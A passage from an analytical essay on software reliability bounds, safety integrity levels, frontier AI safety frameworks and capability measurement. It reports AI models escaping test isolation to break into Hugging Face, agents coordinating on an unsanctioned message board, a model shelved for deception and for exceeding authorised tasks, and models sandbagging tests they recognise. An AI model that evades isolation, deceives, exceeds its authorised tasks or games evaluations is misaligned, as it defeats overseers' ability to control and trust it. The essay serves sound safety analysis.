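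Butler and Finelli examined ways to shorten the test, including running many copies of the system at once. For a system with a failure probability of 10<sup>-9</sup> in a 10-hour mission, they calculated that the first failure would take an expected 1.14 million years to appear on one machine and 114 years on 10,000 machines. They assumed testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such an expensive system. Computing has since become much cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that engineers can run very long tests on emulators. The main doubts are then whether the emulator behaves like the real system and whether the software that checks the answers is correct.

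Another approach is to extrapolate from the bugs already fixed. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Testing finds the frequent bugs first and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

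Developers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote on each answer. If each of three versions fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested whether versions fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail.

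Testing also cannot establish that versions fail independently at such low rates. Suppose two versions each fail at a rate of 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour and fail together at a rate of 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour. A century of testing would probably reveal no shared failure, even though shared failures are about a thousand times as frequent as they would be if the versions failed independently.

Past success justifies only limited confidence in future success. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for *t* hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failure. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects, an observer who also started with no opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance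 that the next project will not succeed.

These results do not set one numerical ceiling for all software. In their retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini call the idea of such a ceiling absurd, because a nuclear protection program may have only a few lines of code while an air traffic control system is enormous. They recommend that engineers state how confident they are in each claim. If the evidence cannot support a very low failure rate, society can openly accept a less strict requirement or decide not to use the system. Ladkin (2005) likewise advises engineers to give up claims of ultra-low failure rates that they cannot demonstrate. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses are "so often wrong" in concluding that accidents are sufficiently improbable.

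### Why AI test prompts do not fit the formula

The 3/*n* bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Tests of AI models usually meet neither condition.

Testers often write a few hundred templates and generate variations on each. Suppose 30,000 prompts come from 300 templates, and the model passes all of them. If it treats every variation of a template alike, the test amounts to 300 trials, and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. If results within a template are only partly correlated, statisticians divide the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 100 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.5, the 30,000 prompts count as about 590 independent ones, and the bound is about 1 in 200. Running a single prompt thousands of times gives a good estimate of how often the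 model fails on that prompt, but not on others.

Users also send things that testers did not think of, such as very long conversations, unusual languages and documents with hidden instructions. Dietterich (2025) points out that learning theory gives statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If real use concentrates where those data were sparse, errors can be arbitrarily large. A bound from test prompts has the same weakness. Developers can sample prompts from real conversations, but the sample reflects past users of an earlier model, and attackers are even harder to represent. An AI agent's actions also affect what it encounters next, so a new model may create situations that the old one never faced.

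Errors in grading weaken the bound further. If the grader misses half of all failures, a clean test supports a bound of 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*. A confirmed failure, however, is informative no matter how the testers chose the prompt. Test results can therefore usefully trigger stronger safeguards even when a clean result cannot support a verdict on safety.

### Nines of safety

Small probabilities are awkward to compare and combine. The mathematician Terence Tao proposed a more convenient unit in *Nines of safety* (Tao, 2021). The number of nines is −log<sub>10</sub> *q*, where *q* is the probability of the bad outcome. A 90 per cent chance of safety is one nine, 99 per cent is two and 99.9 per cent is three. One round of Russian roulette has 0.8 nines. Some differences are easier to see in nines than in percentages. Success rates of 98 and 99 per cent differ by 0.3 nines, while 50 and 51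 per cent differ by only 0.01. An on-demand SIL is already a rough count of nines, since a SIL 3 function has between three and four.

Repeating a risk *n* times independently lowers safety by about log<sub>10</sub> *n* nines. An activity with four nines of safety over a day loses 2.6 when repeated daily for a year, which leaves 1.4 nines, or about a 4 per cent chance of failure.

A precaution adds its nines to the total if it fails independently of everything else. A filter with three nines and a monitor with two would together provide five. If their failures are not independent, the monitor adds only the nines it achieves on the requests that the filter misses. If it misses one in five of those, it adds 0.7 nines, for a total of 3.7.

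Measuring the monitor's contribution takes a lot of testing. To show that the monitor catches 99% (two nines) of the attacks that the filter misses, a developer needs to test it on about 300 of them and see it catch every one. If the filter misses 1 attack in 1,000, the developer has to run about 300,000 attacks to collect those 300.

Correlation between repetitions has the opposite effect. Tao imagines a workforce in which trained workers never fail at a task and untrained workers always do. If 1 per cent are untrained, a randomly chosen worker provides two nines whether they perform the task once or a thousand times.

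In a discussion of *Nines of safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that such probabilities suit repeated events but not existential risk. A probability can also express confidence about a single event, as it does for Littlewood and Strigini, but then nobody can check the number of nines by counting failures.

### Integrity levels for AI

Existing standards largely discourage the use of AI in the most critical functions. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), IEC 61508 advises against AI at SIL 2 or above because it may make software harder to understand, predict and verify. ISO 26262, by contrast, does not mention AI. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) says that railways do not use AI for safety-critical tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track, because these need higher SILs.

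Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that engineers can assign a SIL to an AI system in the usual way, because that step treats any control system as a black box. Part of the permitted random failure rate would then have to cover the model's errors. Meeting the target is the difficult part. Suppose a camera system must achieve SIL 1, with at most 10<sup>-5</sup> dangerous failures per hour, and half of that allowance goes to a model that classifies ten images a second. The model may then make one dangerous error in about 7 billion images. Under the 3/*n* rule, testers would need over 20 billion independent images without such an error, but successive video frames are far from independent.

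*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert et al., 2023) focuses on how rigorously AI systems are developed and verified. It combines the ordinary SIL with the complexity of the AI's task, judged by how varied the inputs are and how little the outputs are predetermined. The resulting "AI-SIL" helps engineers choose development and verification methods. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach et al., 2024) instead uses a type of neural network to assess which SIL an AI-based system could achieve. Such a rating can help a developer find weaknesses, but it is no substitute for evidence about the failure rate.

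Feakins and colleagues see a possible parallel between SILs and the levels in frontier safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. They suggest that common industry standards for the individual hazards within those levels would be useful, despite long-standing reservations about SILs. The parallel is closest in how rigorous the work must be. A SIL also sets a target failure rate for a particular function, whereas a capability threshold need not specify how often a model's safeguards may fail.

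International standards bodies have moved slowly. Their main document, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), offers guidance but sets no requirements. It considers how AI is used and how far existing safety standards can cover the technology. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a summary from a German occupational safety body, describes the report's treatment of risk levels as qualitative.

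Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. The part with examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. ISO/PAS 8800, first published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and includes a chapter on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems (ISO, 2024).

According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the TS 22440 requirements are planned to cover conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe. Engineers can assign the SIL to such a function, which acts as a guard, instead of to the AI. For instance, a neural network may steer a robot arm if a simple device stops the arm whenever a person comes near. But the guard needs something simple to measure and a safe state to switch to. No equally simple measurement shows whether a language model's answer helps with a biological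 weapon. The guard is therefore often another AI model, and developers have the same trouble establishing its failure rate.

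## Capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks

AI developers cannot yet show how rarely a model or its safeguards will fail, so most of their safety policies rely on capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

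### From a threat to a safeguard

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI went through the whole procedure with Astra, a model it was preparing to release. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. Astra was the first model it had placed at that level.

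Criminals or spies could use a model to break into well-defended systems, or the model could attack such systems without anyone asking it to. OpenAI's Critical threshold describes the abilities that would make either possible. A model meets the threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them. The threshold also covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

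OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can exploit known flaws. Astra scored 100 per cent, so the test could not measure how far its ability extended beyond that level, and Astra might have seen some of the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

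On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical ability. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. No score settled the matter. The threshold's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI's staff had to judge whether success against a browser and an operating system would carry over to others.

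A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and added monitors that can stop suspicious activity. It also trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. On a set of jailbreak tests, in which testers try to trick a model into helping, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it did not say what refusal rate would have been too low. Although it had many test results, OpenAI relied on judgment to decide both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were adequate.

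### How three frameworks compare

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from 17 April. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its framework, which dates from April 2025. On 28 September, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

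| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment |
| Levels | One threshold for each hazard | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical |
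| Response | Company plans, with stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Safeguards before release, and at Critical during development too | Early assessment at Tracked, full measures at Critical |

The three companies track different risks. OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattacks, which a model like Astra could cross, but Anthropic's policy has none. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not track harmful manipulation, but the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, has risk tiers for it.

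The consequences of crossing a threshold also vary. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Since February 2026 it has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, for instance if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

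All three frameworks treat the thresholds as separate limits, so a model's inability to help make biological weapons does not offset its cyber abilities. Each threshold is scalar only in the weak sense that it divides one kind of ability into "below" and "above". Anthropic, for example, has one threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. It has another for models that can replace the few hundred specialists whose skills a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Most people would rank the second ability higher, but the two have no common unit, and nobody can calculate that a model is 20 per cent short of either.

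Anthropic began in 2023 with a policy closer to a single scale, in which an AI Safety Level (ASL) could describe a whole model. In October 2024 the company restricted the term to sets of safeguards, so that it could match safeguards to specific abilities. In March 2025 it added that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model may advance quickly in one area and slowly in another, and a single level for the whole model would then be too strict about one hazard or too lax about the other.

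A few thresholds contain numbers, mostly those for automated AI research. One of OpenAI's criteria for Critical self-improvement is that AI produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 set numerical conditions for release. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons, and lied in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure.

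Outsiders can check xAI's numerical limits far more easily than a phrase like "significantly help", but the limits are weak. A model that lies 49 per cent of the time would pass. If a model answers 1 restricted question in 20 and each attempt is independent, somebody who asks 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting an answer. The limits also measure how a model behaves on a fixed set of questions, whereas the prose thresholds of xAI's rivals concern what somebody could do with it. Those thresholds are closer to the harm but harder to enforce.

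*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Almost none of the companies set a quantitative limit on risk, specified which capabilities would lead them to pause development, or searched systematically for unknown hazards. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the grades apply to older versions of their frameworks. The grades also measure the quality of a company's written policy, not whether the company follows it.

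### Compute as a legal trigger

Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on training compute. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer of such a model with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and explain how it sets and assesses its capability thresholds, which the law leaves the developer to choose.

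Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 29 days and 10<sup>26</sup> in 290 days. A project of that size is expensive and hard to hide. The rule also does not affect universities and small companies, and it applies even if a developer's own tests find nothing dangerous.

The case against using compute as a threshold gets stronger with time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will need about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years, which is below both legal thresholds. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, or give a finished model more time to reason, and the model's training compute won't fully reflect the gain in ability. Governments can adjust the thresholds, as the AI Act lets the European Commission do, but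 lowering them to keep up with algorithms would bring in more and more harmless models. OpenAI's governance framework states that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on the legal compute thresholds, so the company can apply its own tests to a model below them.

### The margin before the threshold

If a developer waits until a test demonstrates a dangerous ability, the safeguards may come too late. A cautious developer therefore acts while the test result is still below the threshold. The gap between the result and the threshold is the closest thing in a frontier safety framework to an engineer's safety margin, and it has to cover several kinds of error.

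Tests can understate a model's ability when elicitation is weak, meaning that testers fail to bring out everything the model can do. A tester with a week and a few simple prompts may miss what an attacker achieves with months of work and better tools. Anthropic decided in 2024 that its testers should match the effort it expects from attackers. Safeguards can also hide ability, because a model that refuses a task gets a low score even if it could have done it. OpenAI therefore reported Astra's results on its new exploit test with the access it planned for approved security researchers, not with the default restrictions.

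A model can also improve after the test. Heim and Koessler estimate that later refinements can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute, which gives some idea of how large a buffer might be needed. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a 6× buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer with this buffer tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a model that only just passes one test still has a factor of 1.5 left at the next.

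Anthropic dropped the 6× buffer in October 2024, 13 months after introducing it. It said the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough" to predict how large the buffer should be, and asked instead for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. The change made sense if nobody knew whether 6 was the right number, but an informal estimate gives outsiders much less to check than a 6× buffer did.

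The hardest error to allow for is a model recognising a test and changing its behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility that this is more common than the company believes as a limitation of its misalignment assessment. A buffer works when the error is limited. If a model scores 40 on a test, its true ability is 50 and the danger level is 60, a buffer of 15 is enough. If the model deliberately scores 10 when its true ability is 70, the same buffer is useless. A developer worried about this needs other evidence, such as records of what the model does in real work or measurements of its internal activity.

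Since April 2026, Google DeepMind's framework has called for an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a model reaches a Tracked Capability Level, before it reaches the Critical one, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes. OpenAI achieved a similar effect with Astra by shifting the burden of proof. Once it could not rule out Critical ability, it required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, more than three weeks before it settled the question. Neither method requires knowing the size of the gap, but both depend on someone recognising early signs.

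The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, uses the term "safety margin" itself. In the safety chapter, signatories agree to define risk tiers that are measurable and based on model capabilities. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a margin that is appropriate to that risk. It must take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

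- the sources of risk, such as a model that becomes more capable after the assessment
- the assessment itself, such as weak elicitation or a poor record of similar assessments
- the safeguards, which attackers may get around

The Code gives no size or formula for the margin. It is more like a list of the partial factors an engineer should consider, with the values left blank. Companies must choose the values and justify them, so regulators can question their choices, but two companies could comply with very different margins.

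### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic has had the most trouble defining its most numerical threshold. A company reaches it when its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. The new pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to speed progress up further.

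Doubling applies to the rate of progress, so it squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a company that normally triples both its compute and its algorithmic efficiency each year makes a 9-fold gain in effective scale. At double speed, it would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which had access to an unredacted version, considered it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97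 corresponds to a 76-fold yearly gain instead of 81-fold, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart.

Anthropic also changed the definition on 8 July, a week before the date METR examined. It clarified that the threshold does not apply if other factors slow research enough to offset the speedup from AI, arguing that progress might then continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". NASA also changed its engine rule as the limit came close, but Anthropic published its change and gave a reason related to the danger it wants to detect.

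*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

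Anthropic's policy allows for this by covering a doubling that the company either observes or expects. That is sensible for a trigger, because by the time a trend in test results confirms an acceleration, the research behind it has already happened. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models, the expected acceleration or the date.

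The consequences of the declaration are also unclear. The policy calls for comprehensive logs of AI development, which AI would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour, along with ambitious security research and outside review of risk reports. It does not require a halt. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". This is difficult partly because some of its commitments apply to "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross this threshold, while a doubling describes the company's research as a whole. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

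### Stopping a model for its behaviour

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers intend. Capability thresholds do not cover this kind of failure. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) cites The Wall Street Journal's account of more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

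If this model and the Astra that OpenAI had already cleared for release were both above the same capability threshold, that threshold could not have distinguished them. They differed in how they tended to use their abilities. The Critical designation may still have mattered indirectly, because OpenAI had said that models with such strong cyber abilities must meet a very high standard of alignment. Crossing the threshold therefore raises the required standard, and other tests determine whether a model meets it.

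### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious test of the thresholds came in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to allow a full evaluation, and the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. In a brief investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

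Fortune (2026) reported that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI had designated neither model Critical. It had treated its leading models as High for cybersecurity since February, but that level mainly governs what must be in place before release. The harm therefore came from models below Critical, the level at which the framework would have required stronger safeguards throughout development.

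OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company had adequate safeguards but did not apply them where the models were running. Its monitoring focused on internal use and the largest training runs, and did not cover every test in which a model could use tools. Jakub Pachocki's explanation was that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

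A higher or lower threshold would have helped only in part, because a developer has to run the test before it knows whether a model has crossed it. Careful elicitation adds to the danger because testers remove safeguards to see the model's full ability. If the isolation fails, the most accurate test of a dangerous model also exposes the outside world to it. The test therefore needs its own safeguards, chosen on the assumption that the model may be more capable than expected.

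OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, strengthened the isolation of its test environments and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also built a trap into a version of the test to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56 per cent of trials, and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but zero attempts in, say, 100 independent trials would still be compatible with a true attempt rate of 3 per cent, and a model that recognised the trap would also make no attempts.

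OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools on models "of Sol capability or higher". It estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. The new trigger compares each model with a known one instead of describing a dangerous ability. This is quick and covers a model before anyone has tested it for a particular hazard. But OpenAI must decide which models are at least as capable as Sol, even when a model is better than Sol at writing software and worse at finding security flaws.

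## Whether AI capability can be measured on one scale

A rule that covers models "of Sol capability or higher" works only if somebody can rank models by capability. Developers run dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and a new model may do better on some and worse on others. A capability index fits one score to all these results.

### How many scores become one

Principal component analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales the columns to the same spread, then finds the weighted sum of them that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. The share of variance it explains is its own variance divided by the total variance of the columns. With only two benchmarks, the first component explains 90 per cent if their correlation is 0.8 and 50 per cent if they are uncorrelated,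 so the share means little without the number of benchmarks.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, gives each model an ability α and each task a difficulty θ:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(α − θ)</sup>)

Here β sets how sharply success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. Suppose β is 1, an easy task has difficulty 0 and a hard task has difficulty 2. A model with ability 1 solves the easy task 73 per cent of the time and the hard one 27 per cent. A model with ability 3 solves the easy task 95 per cent of the time and the hard one 73 per cent. The same gain in ability adds 22 percentage points on the easy task and 46 on the hard one, so an average of raw scores depends heavily on which tasks the testers chose. Item response theory corrects for this and lets analysts compare models that took different tests, as long as enough other models took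 both.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to whole benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimated a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark and an ability for each model by fitting them all to the scores at once. The research group Epoch AI, which publishes the index, fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two values are a convention and don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable.

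### Evidence for one main dimension

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed about 100 public language models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. The first principal component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, explained about 80 per cent of the variation in standard benchmark scores. Adding the second and third, which reflected reasoning and programming, raised this to about 97 per cent. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, found a general factor that explained 85 per cent of the variance among more than a thousand models. Many of those were variants of the same few base models, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

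Epoch AI's Greg Burnham ran a similar analysis on newer models in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). The first component again corresponded to general ability. Anthropic's Claude models stood out on the second, with good results on agentic tasks and weaker ones on vision and mathematics.

A common dimension is unsurprising, since more training compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything. But even if this dimension explains most of the variance in benchmark scores, the rest may include dangerous capabilities. Suppose 19 of 20 benchmarks rise and fall together, and the twentieth, which measures help with biological weapons, is unrelated to them. The first component then explains 95 per cent of the variance but does not help predict the weapons score. The share of variance it explains depends on how many benchmarks cover each skill, not on how much damage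 the skill can do.

The share of variance that the first component explains also depends on which models are compared. Suppose two benchmarks each measure general ability plus unrelated noise with a variance of 1. If ability has a variance of 9 across all models, weak and strong, the first component explains 95 per cent of the variance in scores. Among leading models, whose abilities are closer together, the variance in ability might be only 1, and the share drops to 75 per cent. A general score is therefore least informative for telling leading models apart, which is what regulators mostly need to do.

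Training can also change how the skills relate to each other. Epoch AI found that AI progress had recently accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have deliberately trained their models to improve. It warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

### Unequal steps

A safety margin requires a scale that shows how far apart two levels of capability are, as well as which is higher. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure shows these distances. A one-point gain on a capability index, unlike a one-degree rise in Celsius, may represent different amounts of improvement at different points on the scale.

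The formula above shows why. When β = 1, we can replace α with *A* = e<sup>α</sup> and θ with *D* = e<sup>θ</sup>. The probability of success becomes *A*/(*A* + *D*), and every prediction stays the same. But a model line that gains one unit of α each year multiplies its *A* by about 2.7 annually. An analyst using α would report steady progress, an analyst using *A* would report accelerating progress, and no test score could show which was right.

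Estimates of how fast AI is progressing can depend on how a capability scale is spaced. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the public part of METR's case that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled centres on a capability index. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and METR's uncertainty range for the pace of progress ran from about 1.3 to 3. The same scores would give different figures if the index were spaced differently. METR's conclusion doesn't depend only on the index, but most of its other evidence is redacted, so outsiders mainly see the part that does.

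### METR's time horizon

METR ties capability to something outside the tests, the time a skilled person needs. Its staff timed people on software tasks, had each model attempt each task several times, and scored every run as a pass or a fail. For each model they then fitted

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

where *t* is the human time and *h* is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. This is the item response formula, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 1.2 hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 20 seconds. The curve fits poorly that far from the middle, but the example shows how much depends on the success rate one asks for.

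METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that AI time horizons, which measure task length by how long a person would take, doubled about every 7 months in the original trend, and possibly every 4 months in 2024. It found broadly similar trends in other fields, such as scientific questions and computer use. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026, models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

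The growth rate is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human times, doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic timing error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, a rise from 4 hours to 8 is really a rise from 2 hours to 4, which is still one doubling. An error that grows with task length would change the trend, for instance if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

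Estimates of an individual model's time horizon can be very uncertain. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). If a regulator had set a limit at 10 hours, nobody could have said whether the model exceeded it. METR had few long tasks, so each one strongly affected the estimate. shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for leading models at the time, many of them cybersecurity exercises, and pointed out that a developer could train on similar tasks.

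The method of analysis also affects the measured horizon, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows. Excluding public tasks reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 to about 7 hours. Changing all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because those failures had stretched the fitted curve. Under a limit on the 50 per cent horizon, the better model would have counted as the safer one. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which better results on hard tasks can lower the 80 per cent horizon.

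In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models to examine whether longer tasks are harder for AI. They let difficulty follow a flexible curve, instead of a straight line, when plotted against the logarithm of the time humans take. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

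Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (*R*² = 0.996), more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to track a real ability common to these tasks. The analysis casts doubt on the label in minutes and hours, which made the chart easy to understand. The result also applies only to the kind of tasks METR used. They cite work in which human time predicted AI success poorly, on video understanding and on a wide range of ordinary jobs.

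Analysts can use the same data to answer different questions. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than people. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50 per cent horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four plausible statistical models that described past progress equally well but gave very different forecasts. A developer estimating how soon its models would reach a limit could therefore get a comfortable or an alarming answer, depending on the measure and statistical model it chose.

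### Why measurement is getting harder

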